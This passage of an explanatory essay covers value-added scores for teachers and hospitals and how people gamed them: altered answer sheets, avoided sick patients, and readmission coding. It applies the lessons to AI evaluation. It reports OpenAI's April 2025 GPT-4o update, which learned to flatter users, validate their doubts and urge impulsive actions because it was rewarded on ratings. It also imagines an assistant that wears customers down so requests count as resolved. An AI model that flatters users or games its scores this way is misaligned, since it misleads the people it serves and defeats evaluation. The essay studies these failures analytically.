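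The paper's best-known estimate, which builds on this figure, is that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would raise the present value of a class's lifetime income by about $250,000. Teachers in the bottom 5% are about two standard deviations below average, so for a class of 28 the first-year gain would be roughly 28 × 2 × $7,000, or $400,000. The published estimate is lower because very weak teachers tend to drift back towards the average. If a district has to identify these teachers from three years of noisy scores, the gain falls to $185,000.

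Chetty and colleagues repeated the analysis using teachers who moved, as they had when estimating forecast bias. When these moves raised the average value-added of a grade's teachers by one standard deviation, college attendance rose by 0.86 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.23. Attendance changed in the year the staff changed, not in the years before or after. For earnings, the estimate was too imprecise to be useful, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of $581 a year to a gain of $665.

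The lifetime-income figures therefore depend entirely on the comparison of classrooms and on the assumption that an advantage measured at age 28 lasts until retirement. The evidence for the effect on college attendance is much stronger.

Nobody scores teachers directly on their students' earnings. Chetty and colleagues considered it, but found that their baseline did not remove sorting for earnings as it had for test scores. Last year's test score predicts this year's much better than it predicts a salary sixteen years later, which also depends on family money and connections. A more important outcome can therefore be harder to adjust for students' starting points. Earnings are also known only after the teacher has taught for many more years, or left.

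### The dispute over the long-run effects

Rothstein repeated this study too, using North Carolina data. The data didn't include adult earnings, so the outcomes were high-school graduation, grades, class rank and plans for college. The original methods again gave similar results. A teacher one standard deviation better raised the graduation rate by 0.34 percentage points and the share of students planning to attend college by 0.60 percentage points.

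Rothstein objects that teachers with higher scores tend to work in schools with better-off students. Based on their records alone, students whose teachers scored one standard deviation higher were already 0.8 percentage points more likely to enroll in college. These students probably also had unrecorded advantages, which matter more for college than for one year's progress on a test. A baseline that is good enough for test scores may therefore not be good enough for college enrollment.

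When Rothstein added the characteristics of each teacher's students to the final comparison, the effects in the classroom comparison shrank by 14–45%. In the analysis of teachers who moved, adjusting for students' earlier scores cut the effects by 33–80%, and none remained statistically significant. Rothstein concluded that value-added scores may be completely uninformative about teachers' long-run effects.

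In their reply, Chetty and colleagues argue that the extra adjustments remove part of the effect the study is meant to measure. If good teachers tend to get well-prepared students, then in a regression that includes both, some of the teachers' effect will show up as an effect of the students' preparation. When they simulated data in which their own assumptions held exactly, Rothstein's method gave the wrong answer. They also object to adjusting for earlier scores in the analysis of teachers who moved, for the reasons they gave in the dispute over forecast bias. But they agree that the classroom comparison needs "a very strong assumption": that the records capture everything relevant about who gets which teacher.

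Their simulation shows that Rothstein's method can go wrong, but not that the original method is right, since nobody knows whether its assumptions hold in real schools. The North Carolina data can't settle the matter either. With the adjustment, the estimated effect on plans for college is 0.41 points with a standard error of 0.24, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9. Because that interval includes both zero and the 0.82 points from New York, the estimate isn't significantly different from zero, but it doesn't show that value-added is uninformative about plans for college.

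### Effects that fade

Most of a teacher's effect on test scores disappears within a few years. Chetty and colleagues found that in New York about 25% of it remained after three or four years, and that it then seemed to stop falling. The effect may fade because students memorised answers without understanding them. But it could also fade after good teaching, if later tests cover new material or later teachers give more time to students who are behind.

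This makes the adult results puzzling, because the effect on earnings was about as large as one would predict if the original test-score gain had not faded. Perhaps teachers who raise scores also teach habits that tests don't measure and that matter later.

Gilraine and Pope (2020), in *Making Teaching Last*, tried to separate the part that lasts from the part that fades. They used records of about 650,000 elementary school students in a large urban district and scored each teacher twice, on students' results at the end of the year and on the same students' results a year later, allowing for the next teacher's effect. In simplified form,

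> this year's adjusted score = lasting effect + temporary effect + noise
>
> next year's adjusted score = lasting effect + noise

Suppose one teacher's students finish 0.20 above their baseline and are 0.05 above it a year later, while another's finish 0.12 above and are 0.10 above a year later. An ordinary value-added score ranks the first teacher higher, even though the second teacher's lasting effect is twice as large.

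About 60% of ordinary value added was temporary. Students of teachers with large temporary effects did no better in high school than other students, while those whose teachers had large lasting effects had higher graduation rates, better grades and fewer absences. If a district dismissed the bottom 5% of teachers by ordinary value added, over 70% of them would have kept their jobs under a rule based on lasting effects.

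If schools knew teachers' immediate and lasting effects perfectly, basing dismissals on the lasting effects instead of the immediate ones would make them two to three times as beneficial to students. With three years of real data, the switch would raise the number of extra high-school graduates by only about a fifth, although it would have a much larger effect on the number of students who take the SAT, a college admission test. The gain is smaller with real data because next year's results are a noisier measure of this year's teacher.

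There is often a trade-off like this between an outcome that is precise and one that is relevant. If noise is the only error in a score, the benefit of choosing by it is proportional to

> correlation between true effects on the measured outcome and on the desired one × √reliability

Suppose an immediate outcome has a correlation of 0.6 with the desired outcome and a reliability of 0.5. Multiplying the correlation by the square root of the reliability gives 0.42. A delayed outcome that is exactly the desired one, but has a reliability of only 0.25, gives 0.50 and is the better choice. With thousands of requests a day, an AI company can push the immediate outcome's reliability close to 1, but the product will never exceed 0.6. The delayed outcome's product would exceed 0.6 once more data raised its reliability above 0.36.

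### What test scores leave out

Teachers also affect students in ways that neither current nor later tests measure. Jackson (2018), in *What Do Test Scores Miss?*, studied about 574,000 ninth graders in North Carolina and combined their absences, suspensions, grades and promotion to tenth grade into an index of behaviour. Jackson then calculated two value-added scores for each teacher, one for test results and one for behaviour.

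Teachers' effects on behaviour and on test scores were only weakly related, with a correlation of about 0.15. Among the third of teachers who improved behaviour most, 58% were above average at raising test scores, not much more than the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. Effects on behaviour also predicted students' later outcomes far better. According to Jackson's summary in Education Next, having a teacher one standard deviation better at improving behaviour raised a student's chance of graduating on time by 1.46 percentage points, compared with 0.12 points for a teacher one standard deviation better at raising test scores.

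Including grades weakens the index, because grades reflect what students know as well as how they behave. The National Council on Teacher Quality, a research and advocacy group, objected that counting grades as behaviour means the index includes some of the teacher's academic effect. It added that the index no longer significantly predicted later outcomes once Jackson removed grades.

*How to Measure a Teacher* (Backes, Cowan and colleagues, 2024) partly answers this, using a similar index for Massachusetts students in grades 7, 8 and 10. When course grades were removed from the index, the estimated effect on graduation rose from 0.54 to 0.58 points and the effect on college enrolment rose from 1.10 to 1.39. Both remained significant. An index of course grades alone predicted neither graduation nor enrolment.

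Backes and colleagues also found that which measure predicts better depends on the later outcome. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, of having a teacher one standard deviation better on each measure, with standard errors in brackets.

| Later outcome | Value added to test scores | Value added to behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Graduating from high school | 0.02 (0.08) | 0.54 (0.24) |
| Enrolling in college | 0.15 (0.12) | 1.10 (0.34) |
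| Enrolling in a selective college | 0.40 (0.11) | 0.06 (0.19) |

This makes sense if attendance and conduct decide whether a struggling student graduates, while knowledge decides whether a strong one gets into a selective college. The effect of test-score value added on enrolment is also much smaller than New York's 0.82 points. But when Backes and colleagues used teachers who moved, they estimated an effect of 0.77 points with a standard error of 0.42, so the two places may not differ.

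Teachers' effects on test scores seem to predict students' later academic success well, but not whether they are later arrested. Rose, Schellenberg and Shem-Tov (2021), in *The Effects of Teacher Quality*, linked North Carolina's school records to arrest records. They found that teachers' effects on test scores were unrelated to their effects on later arrests, while teachers who reduced suspensions and improved attendance also reduced arrests. Lavy and Megalokonomou (2024), in *Alternative Measures of Teachers' Value Added*, studied high schools that assigned teachers to classes at random and looked at students' later university education. They found that value added to test scores predicted long-term outcomes as accurately as a measure built from long-term outcomes did.

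Petek and Pope (2023), in *The Multidimensional Impact of Teachers on Students*, simulated dismissing low-scoring teachers and found that choosing them by both test scores and student behaviour improved most long-term outcomes by over 50% more than choosing them by test scores alone. An AI company could likewise score a coding assistant both on whether its code passes the tests and on how long other programmers later take to change it. The first score will be of almost no use for predicting the second if their correlation is 0.15, as it was between the two measures for Jackson's teachers.

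### The same answers, scored differently

After choosing a test, a school still has to decide how to turn answers into a score. The simplest way is to count correct answers. Many testing programmes instead use statistical models, some of which give more weight to questions that separate strong students from weak ones, or allow for lucky guesses. Two students who each get six out of ten questions right can then receive different scores.

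In *The Sensitivity of Value-Added Estimates to Test Scoring Decisions*, Gilbert, Soland and Domingue (2025) used 18 datasets from education experiments in several countries. They scored the same answers in ten ways and calculated the value added of each teacher or school with each method. A teacher's or school's highest and lowest percentile ranks differed by more than 20 points on average, and over half of the teachers and schools moved between quarters of the ranking.

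These figures make the disagreement look larger than it is. The gap is between the two most extreme of ten rankings, and anyone near the boundary between two quarters can cross it by moving one place. In one data set of 20 classes, the ten rankings agreed almost perfectly by the study's measure of consistency (0.97 out of 1), yet 55% of the classes appeared in more than one quarter. Their average gap of about 17 percentile points is only three or four places among 20. Much of the disagreement also came from one unusual method, which scores the tests from the start and end of the year together. The rankings differed less when every student had answered every question. Little of the data came from the kind of test that American states use to judge schools.

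Gilbert and colleagues suggest adding the variance between scoring methods to the usual sampling variance. This typically raised the standard errors by about 10%, which is small compared with the noise in most teachers' scores. For AI models, disagreement between scoring methods could easily be the larger source of error. If the standard error rises by 10%, the standard deviation between scoring methods is about 0.46 times the original standard error. A hundred times as much data would cut the sampling error to a tenth, so if the scoring methods still disagreed as much as before, their disagreement would be more than four times as large as the sampling error.

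For a customer-service assistant, the equivalent decision is what counts as a resolved request. A request could count as resolved if the customer clicked "yes", if the customer didn't write again within a week, or if an auditor judged the problem solved. An assistant that exhausts people until they give up will do well by the second definition. A company can rank assistants under all three definitions and distrust any lead that appears under only one.

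### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is a well-documented case of an AI model doing well on a measured outcome and badly on quality. The company released the update on April 24 and 25, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

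The update combined several changes, including better use of the model's memory of past conversations, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI already trained the model on many rewards, such as those for correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thought user ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, so the ratings may not be the only cause.

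In OpenAI's usual checks before the release, scores on standard tests generally looked good. A small share of users tried the new version in an A/B test, and their ratings, preferences between paired answers and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for it. OpenAI released the model on the strength of the test scores and user data, despite the testers' concerns.

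By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later called the release "the wrong call" and promised to block future releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good.

Nothing suggests that the A/B test was unfair. Suppose the update raised approval by 4 points because flattery added 6 and worse advice took away 2. A perfectly randomised test would correctly measure the 4-point gain in approval. No statistical refinement would reveal the 2-point loss, because users' ratings did not separate the advice from the flattery.

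The test also measured much the same thing as the new reward. If training teaches a model to win thumbs-up by flattery, a test that counts thumbs-up will record the flattery as an improvement. A useful check must measure an outcome that the training did not target, such as an expert's judgement of whether the advice was sound. The testers' unease was vague, but it met this condition because it was not based on the ratings.

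In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it will help less when people enjoy being agreed with for years.

### Short-term stand-ins for long-term outcomes

Companies rarely wait to measure a change's long-term effects and instead use a surrogate, a short-term outcome that stands in for a later one. Medicine has long done the same. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, a 2023 paper on such methods, gives the example of AIDS treatments, where doctors can measure the amount of virus in a patient's blood long before they can count deaths.

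A common method combines several short-term outcomes into a prediction of the long-term one, known as a surrogate index. Suppose past records show that 80% of users who were active on at least four days of their first week still subscribed a year later, compared with 50% of other users. In a week-long A/B test, a new version raises the share of active users from 40% to 50%. The predicted effect on subscriptions is

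> (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50%) − (0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50%) = 65% − 62% = 3 points

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out the two assumptions behind such a prediction. Surrogacy means that the version makes no difference to subscriptions among users who were equally active in the first week. Comparability means that the 80% and 50% figures from past records still apply to the users in the experiment.

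Surrogacy requires more than a strong correlation between the short-term and long-term outcomes. Students with high test scores earn more as adults, but the teachers Jackson studied changed their students' chances of graduating in ways that did not pass through test scores. Surrogacy therefore fails for teachers because test scores miss part of their effect.

A new AI model can also violate surrogacy because users keep talking to it long after a one-week experiment ends, whereas a teacher's class ends in June, around the time of the test. If a flattering model encourages bad decisions that lead 5% of all users to cancel over the following months, the true effect in the example is 3 − 5 = −2 points. The first week's data can't show this, because the cancellations come from what the model does in later weeks. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments*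 (2023) concludes that surrogate methods cannot reliably capture the effect of a lasting treatment unless the experiment is long or the surrogates are measured over a long period.

The same paper proposes estimating how users change from one period to the next during the experiment and projecting those changes forward. If each week with a model lowers users' trust a little, four weeks of data may be enough to predict the rest of the year. The method assumes that the pattern continues, so it would fail to predict a harm that first appears in the sixth month.

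Despite these problems, companies routinely use simple surrogates. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes companies that take the short-run effect on a metric (often over seven days), sometimes multiply it by a conversion factor, and treat the result as the long-run effect.

Surrogates can work well for some products. *PROXIMA* (2026) reports a check by Zhang and colleagues at Netflix, which used 200 A/B tests with 1,098 versions. Predictions from the first 14 days agreed with results at 63 days in 95% of cases. Precision for launch decisions was 79%, so about one in five launches based on these predictions would have been a mistake by the 63-day results. People may also rely on an AI model for advice for much longer than 63 days, and a new layout for a film catalogue is unlikely to change how its users make decisions.

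An AI company could keep a small random group of users on the old version for six months and measure the new version's long-term effect directly. The company may have replaced the new version by then, but the result would still show whether its surrogates had predicted that effect correctly, which is worth knowing before the next release.

### Process measures and patients' outcomes

The choice of outcome is unusually clear for medical advice, because patients either recover or don't. A trial of an AI adviser for doctors can also record a process measure, such as how often independent reviewers find an error in the treatment. The outcome and process measures can easily seem to give conflicting results.

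Suppose that AI advice lowers the rate of treatment errors from 20% to 17%, and that each error raises a patient's risk of not recovering by 10 percentage points. The share of patients who don't recover then falls by only 0.3 points, say from 5% to 4.7%. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a trial needs about 2,600 patients per group to detect the fall in errors and about 80,000 to detect the improvement in recovery. A trial with 10,000 patients per group would almost certainly find fewer errors, but about five times in six it would find no significant difference in recovery.

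That pair of results would fit advice that helps patients slightly, advice that corrects only harmless errors, or advice that makes the doctors' notes more convincing to the reviewers. To tell these apart, the reviewers could grade errors by how dangerous they are and judge the notes without knowing which doctors had the AI. The trial should also report the confidence interval for the effect on recovery, since an interval that rules out serious harm is useful even if it includes zero.

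A trial of a few months can miss slower effects on the doctors. If they come to rely on the adviser and examine patients less carefully, the notes may show no error, because a symptom nobody looked for isn't recorded.

Process measures can still be good predictors. In the ambulance study by Doyle and colleagues, patients were more likely to survive the year at hospitals that often used recommended treatments. But hospitals that follow recommendations closely probably do many other things well, and those may have saved some of the patients. A hospital that began following the recommendations only because someone paid it to might get a smaller benefit.

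## What schools and hospitals did when adjusted outcomes were rewarded

Once a score affects someone's job, pay or reputation, they have a reason to raise it by any available means. A teacher's or hospital's score is an average of adjusted outcomes over the cases that count, so there are three ways to raise it without doing better work: change the recorded outcomes, change which cases count, or lower the baseline. Someone can also work harder on what the score measures and neglect everything else. Some of the best evidence of such gaming comes from schemes that rewarded raw scores, and subtracting a baseline would have prevented only some of it.

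### Altered answer sheets

In 1996, Chicago's public schools began attaching consequences to a multiple-choice test. A school went on probation if fewer than 15% of its students reached the national norm in reading, and the district could close it and dismiss its staff if it didn't improve. Students in some grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up. Both rules used raw scores, without adjusting for where students had started.

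Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), looked for teachers and administrators who had changed their students' answers. They had every answer that students in grades 3 to 7 gave between 1993 and 2000, and they looked for two signs. One is a large gain followed by a small gain or a fall, because students can't repeat a result they didn't earn. Each class got a score for this:

> fluctuation = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

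where the ranks run from 0 for the smallest gain to 1 for the largest. The other sign is a strange pattern of answers. The quickest way to cheat is to fill in the same block of questions for many students, so Jacob and Levitt searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to occur by chance. They also checked whether students missed easy questions and got hard ones right.

Suspicious answers and large score fluctuations can each have an innocent explanation, but they seldom occur together without cheating. The chance of a large fluctuation barely rose as answers became more suspicious among the least suspicious three-quarters of classes, but it rose steeply among the most suspicious classes. Jacob and Levitt extended the nearly flat trend to estimate how many classes would show both signs if nobody cheated. They attributed the excess to cheating, which gave an estimate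 of 3.4% to 5.6% of classes a year, depending on the cutoffs.

The true figure is probably higher, because when Jacob and Levitt themselves altered six answers for half of the students in a class, their method detected fewer than 60% of the cases. In simulations where a teacher had honestly produced equally large gains, it flagged only 2%.

In 2002 the district let them test the method by retesting more than 100 classrooms under supervision, a few weeks after the official test. The table shows the average gain since the previous spring, measured by the official test and by the retest.

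| Classes | Reading, official test | Reading, retest | Mathematics, official test | Mathematics, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Ordinary gains, suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

The city's average gains were 14.3 in reading and 16.9 in mathematics. Teachers suspected of cheating lost most of their extra gains, while the apparently good teachers kept theirs. The middle row probably includes weak teachers who cheated to look average, and a search for unusually large gains would have missed them.

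Cheating increased with the stakes. In classes one standard deviation below average, the probation rule raised the rate of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion rule raised it by about 0.65, from a base of 1.1%. Classes well above average, which were in little danger from either rule, showed no significant change.

Rewarding value added would probably tempt more teachers to cheat, since every teacher can gain from a higher score, not just those with students near a cutoff. In one class where cheating was suspected, students gained 1.7 grade levels in a year, when one is normal, and then fell back. Under a value-added model, the false gain would raise the first teacher's score, and its loss would lower the next teacher's.

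Much of this cheating is easy to prevent. Teachers who gave the test to their own students were about 50% more likely to cheat. Mixed-grade classes, where a cheating teacher would need two sets of correct answers, were 65% less likely to show signs of cheating. But schools can't always be trusted to supervise themselves. *Bad Apples or Bad Orchards?* concludes that large scandals tend to arise when school and district leaders organise the cheating, not when rogue teachers act alone.

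### Patients and students who don't count

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates using an unusually good baseline. New York's adjustment used roughly 40 medical conditions, such as diabetes and kidney failure, that hospitals recorded for this purpose.

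*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons a surgeon might avoid sick patients even when the score adjusts for their risk. First, the surgeon may see risks that the records don't show. If the records put a patient's risk of death at 5%, but the surgeon sees how frail he is and puts it at 12%, operating adds 0.12 to the surgeon's likely deaths and only 0.05 to the expected deaths in the baseline. Second, weak surgeons may do almost as well as good ones with healthy patients, so an easy caseload hides their weakness. Third, sick patients make a score noisier even if the baseline is exactly right. A patient with a 20% risk adds about eight times as much variance as one with a 2% risk, and a surgeon whose reputation could be ruined by one bad year may not want to take the chance.

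A study of bypass patients alone can't detect this behaviour, because it leaves out the patients surgeons turned away. Dranove and colleagues therefore also followed everyone in Medicare who had a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, about 1.8 million people. Heart attacks are emergencies, so surgeons have little influence over who is in this group. The researchers compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states, and measured how sick patients were by their hospital spending in the year before.

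By this measure, bypass patients in the two states became 4–5% less sick relative to those elsewhere, while heart attack patients did not. Heart attack patients became more likely to have a bypass, but only if they had not been in hospital the previous year. Among those who had been, the rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points and, in one of two versions of the analysis, the death rate within a year rose by 0.8 points. But the death rate among patients who had a bypass fell by about 1 point, so anyone who looked only at them would have judged the report cards a success.

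Other evidence is more favourable. *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) found that the share of elderly New Yorkers who went out of state for a bypass fell from 12.5% to 11.3% between 1987 and 1992. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33%, compared with 19% nationally, even though New York's patients were becoming riskier.

The dates of the data may explain part of the conflict. Peterson and colleagues' data end in 1992, just as New York began to name surgeons, while Dranove and colleagues' data continue for two more years. *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?* (Zhang, 2011) points out that a hospital's score gives its surgeons a reason to pass difficult patients to the colleague who treats them best, while a surgeon's own score gives a reason to avoid them. Dranove and colleagues found a somewhat larger shift towards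 healthier patients when they assumed that the effects began in 1993.

Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, compared hospitals in New York from 1991 to 1999. A hospital lost about five bypass patients a month, or 10% of the average hospital's volume, after the state first flagged it for high mortality. All of the loss was among patients with below-average risk, which suggests that patients or their doctors were avoiding the hospital, rather than the hospital turning patients away. The flagged hospitals' risk-adjusted death rate then fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 3.8% before the flag.

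The comparison between flagged and unflagged hospitals is weaker evidence against patient selection than it seems, because it would not show whether surgeons all over the state were turning away the sickest patients. The estimated fall in deaths is probably also too large. Hospitals are flagged partly because of bad luck, so their results would have improved somewhat even if nobody had published anything.

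New York's risk-adjusted death rate for bypass surgery fell from 4.2% in 1989 to 2.1% eight years later, the lowest in the country, according to the National Research Council's *Getting Value Out of Value-Added* (2010). But Cutler and colleagues cite a study that found no significant difference between the declines in New York and Massachusetts from 1990 to 1992, though Massachusetts had no report cards. Surgeons with poor results were four times as likely as others to stop practising in New York within two years of a bad report, although many moved to neighbouring states. The share of bypass patients who were black also fell after the reports began, presumably because surgeons saw them as high-risk, and took almost a decade to recover, according to research by Jha and colleagues that the National Research Council describes.

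Dranove and colleagues measured only the first few years, and they accept that the long-run benefits could be large. Together, the studies make it likely that some surgeons avoided sick patients at first and that some poorly performing surgeons left. The net effect on patients as a whole is unclear.

Schools can influence which students' scores count. Jacob and Levitt cite studies that found schools placed more students in special education after test scores began to matter, and were especially likely to suspend disruptive students during the official testing period. A school judged on raw scores gains by excluding its weakest students, but if scores are adjusted, it gains by excluding students who will fall short of their own baselines, who may include a strong student whose parents have just separated.

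Dranove and colleagues suggest scoring hospitals on everyone with an illness, not just those who had an operation. Patients whom a surgeon turns away would then still count toward the hospital's score. The same rule would suit an AI assistant that can pass requests to human staff. If the company scores it on every request it receives, the hard ones it hands over will still count.

### Holding back to keep next year's target low

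In a value-added model, this year's result becomes part of next year's baseline, so a school that does well this year makes next year's target harder to beat. Economists call this a ratchet effect, a term that comes from factories hiding how much they could produce so that planners would not raise their quotas.

Suppose a school earns a bonus for every point by which its students beat their baselines. Extra effort in fifth grade raises the students' scores by one point. Next year, some of that gain remains, but the baseline has also risen:

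> total gain in the school's score = 1 + share of the gain that lasts − weight on last year's score

If 40% of the gain lasts and the weight is 0.7, the school's total reward is 0.7 points instead of 1, a loss of almost a third. With a gain-score model, which has a weight of 1, the total is only 0.4. The school loses nothing if the share that lasts equals the weight, but the share of a teacher's effect that lasts is usually smaller. The school also loses nothing if the students move to another school after fifth grade, because the higher baseline then counts against the new school.

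Macartney (2016), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, used this last point to test for the ratchet effect in North Carolina, which paid bonuses to the staff of schools that beat their growth targets. Some schools there end at fifth grade, while others keep students until eighth. Macartney found that once the bonuses began, fifth-grade results rose more in the schools that end at fifth grade, as expected if schools respond to the ratchet. Most of the difference seems to come from teachers' effort, and a smaller part from schools' decisions about who teaches which grade.

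This is a strange form of gaming, because the school lowers its own score this year to raise it later. It happens only when schools are scored against a baseline, because a school judged on raw scores has no reason to lower them.

Schools may also want an easier comparison group. In the 1980s, South Carolina rewarded schools for their students' growth and found that schools with richer students won most often. It then grouped schools by their students' socioeconomic status and compared each school only with others in its group. Most people thought this was fair, but the National Research Council notes that schools near a boundary had a reason to try to get into the lower group.

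### Readmissions and the number of diagnoses

Hospitals can lower their baselines by making patients look sicker in their records. The National Research Council reports some evidence that this happened in New York, where the records of patients' earlier conditions changed in ways that improved adjusted death rates. Many people suspected that hospitals did the same in a much larger programme.

The Affordable Care Act of March 2010 created penalties for hospitals that readmitted too many Medicare patients within 30 days. The penalties started in October 2012 at up to 1% of a hospital's Medicare payments, and the maximum later rose to 3%. The program first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. It adjusted readmission rates for patients' risk, and several studies found that the adjusted rates fell quickly between the law's passage and the first penalties.

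In *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated* (2019), Ody, Msall and colleagues calculated adjusted rates in much the same way as the earlier studies:

> adjusted rate = long-run average rate × (actual rate / predicted rate)

The predicted rate depends on the diagnoses in a patient's records from the previous year. If the long-run and actual rates are both 20%, and extra diagnoses raise the predicted rate from 20% to 22%, the adjusted rate falls to 18.2% even though no fewer patients came back.

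Recorded diagnoses did increase sharply, but this was because Medicare's electronic claim form made room for more of them. Until the end of 2010, the form had room for nine or ten diagnoses. A new version, which most hospitals adopted in January 2011, had room for 25. In November 2010, 81% of hospital stays listed nine or ten diagnoses. Two months later, only 15% did, and 70% listed eleven or more.

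Ody and colleagues recalculated the adjusted rates using only the first nine diagnoses on each claim. The yearly decline accelerated after the law passed by 1.04 percentage points with all diagnoses included, but by only 0.54 points with the first nine. The extra diagnoses therefore accounted for 48% of the apparent improvement.

They do not think this was gaming, because the number of diagnoses jumped when the form changed, and the formula leaves out many diagnoses that a hospital records only during the stay being measured. To gain from exaggerating those, a hospital would have had to do it before the stay. Hospitals still had some room to exaggerate during the stay. *Incorporating Present-on-Admission Indicators in Medicare Claims* explains that diagnoses from the stay itself count unless they might be complications of the treatment.

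Later years give more reason for suspicion. *Trends in Diagnosis Related Groups for Inpatient Admissions* found that between 2012 and 2016, hospitals increasingly put patients in the most severe payment categories, and that heart failure and pneumonia were among the conditions with the most notable shifts. But hospitals are also paid more for severe cases, and the shift raised their payments by at least $1.2 billion. Many were also adopting electronic records at the time, so the readmission penalties may have contributed little to the change.

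The other half of the improvement may not be due to the penalties either. After the correction, readmission rates for the targeted conditions still fell by 1.35 percentage points more over 30 months than they would have on the earlier trend. Rates also fell at hospitals exempt from the penalties and for conditions the penalties did not cover. Previous studies had found smaller falls in these two groups, but both had started with lower rates. If readmissions fall by a tenth everywhere, a rate of 20% falls by 2 points and a rate of 15% by 1.5. Ody and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in percentage terms.

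They conclude that the programme either did nothing or reduced readmissions throughout the system by about half as much as people had thought. *Association between Medicare's Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* also makes a large effect less likely. It found that readmissions fell no faster at hospitals with many Medicare patients, which had the most to lose from the penalties, than at other hospitals.

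An AI company could make the same mistake even if nobody games the scores. If it starts recording more about each request, and its baseline treats every recorded complication as a sign that the request is harder, its models will seem to improve as soon as it makes that change. Recalculating the old and new scores from the same fields, as Ody and colleagues did, would reveal the error.

### Effort that follows the score

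Teachers who respond to a reward honestly may still misdirect their effort. Chicago's raw-score cutoffs encouraged schools to concentrate on students who scored near them. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, found that reading and mathematics scores there rose for students in the middle of the distribution, but not for the weakest, after both the 1996 reforms and the federal No Child Left Behind Act. Cheating followed the same pattern. Jacob and Levitt found that teachers most often altered the answers of students between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally, who were the most likely to reach the norm with a little help.

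Averaging adjusted outcomes removes this distortion, because the weakest student's gains count as much as anyone else's. It doesn't stop teachers from shifting effort between subjects, the multitask problem that Holmström and Milgrom described. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), Jacob found that Chicago's scores rose sharply on the high-stakes test, while younger students did no better on a state test with no consequences. Teachers had also shifted time away from science and social studies. A value-added model built on the high-stakes test would have counted the rise as good teaching.

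Some of the extra effort does produce learning. Macartney, McMillan and Petronijevic (2018), in *Teacher Performance and Accountability Incentives*, found that the same North Carolina teachers had higher value added when incentives were stronger. They estimate that the additional effort also raised students' scores in later years, which drilling for one test would be unlikely to do. The effect is modest, though. *A Unifying Framework* estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in teacher effort raises scores by 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for the same increase in teacher ability. This is one reason to expect more from rewards that change who teaches than from rewards that only make the same teachers work harder.

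### Washington and the rest of the country

From 2009, Washington, DC's IMPACT system gave every teacher a yearly score. For the roughly one-sixth of teachers whose students took suitable tests, value added at first made up half of the score, and most of the rest came from classroom observations. The other teachers had no individual value-added score. The district dismissed teachers rated "ineffective" once or "minimally effective" two years in a row. Teachers rated "highly effective" could get bonuses of up to $25,000, and those who earned that rating two years in a row also got a large permanent raise.

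*Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (Dee and Wyckoff, 2015) compared teachers who scored just below a cutoff with those who scored just above it. The two groups were nearly identical except that those below the cutoff faced dismissal. The threat made low-scoring teachers 11 percentage points more likely to leave voluntarily, an increase of more than half. Those who stayed raised their scores the following year by 0.27 standard deviations of teachers' scores. At a higher cutoff, the prospect of a permanent raise increased scores by 0.24 standard deviations.

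These are improvements in the IMPACT score, so they could partly reflect teachers learning to please observers. *Teacher Turnover, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement in DCPS* (Adnot, Dee and colleagues, 2017) later examined students' test results instead. When low-performing teachers left, achievement in their grades rose by 0.21 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.14 in reading. The tests still counted towards the new teachers' scores, but gaming alone is unlikely to explain gains this large.

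During the 2010s, more than forty states overhauled their teacher evaluations, encouraged by federal money, and most began to include some measure of students' progress. In *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale*, Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues (2021) used the differences in when states made these changes to estimate their effect. Nationally, they found no average effect on achievement, with estimates precise enough to rule out a gain as small as 0.015 standard deviations. They also found no effect on high-school graduation or college enrolment.

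The two results conflict less than they seem to. Dee and Wyckoff measured the response of teachers near a cutoff, while Bleiberg and colleagues measured the average over all students. Suppose 30% of teachers are close enough to one of the cutoffs to respond, and each improves by a quarter of a standard deviation. If a standard deviation of teacher quality is worth 0.14 in test scores, as in New York, the average student gains

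> 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.14 = 0.01 standard deviations

which is too small for the national study to rule out. Replacing weak teachers should add to this every year, though, so a country full of systems like Washington's would probably have shown an effect eventually.

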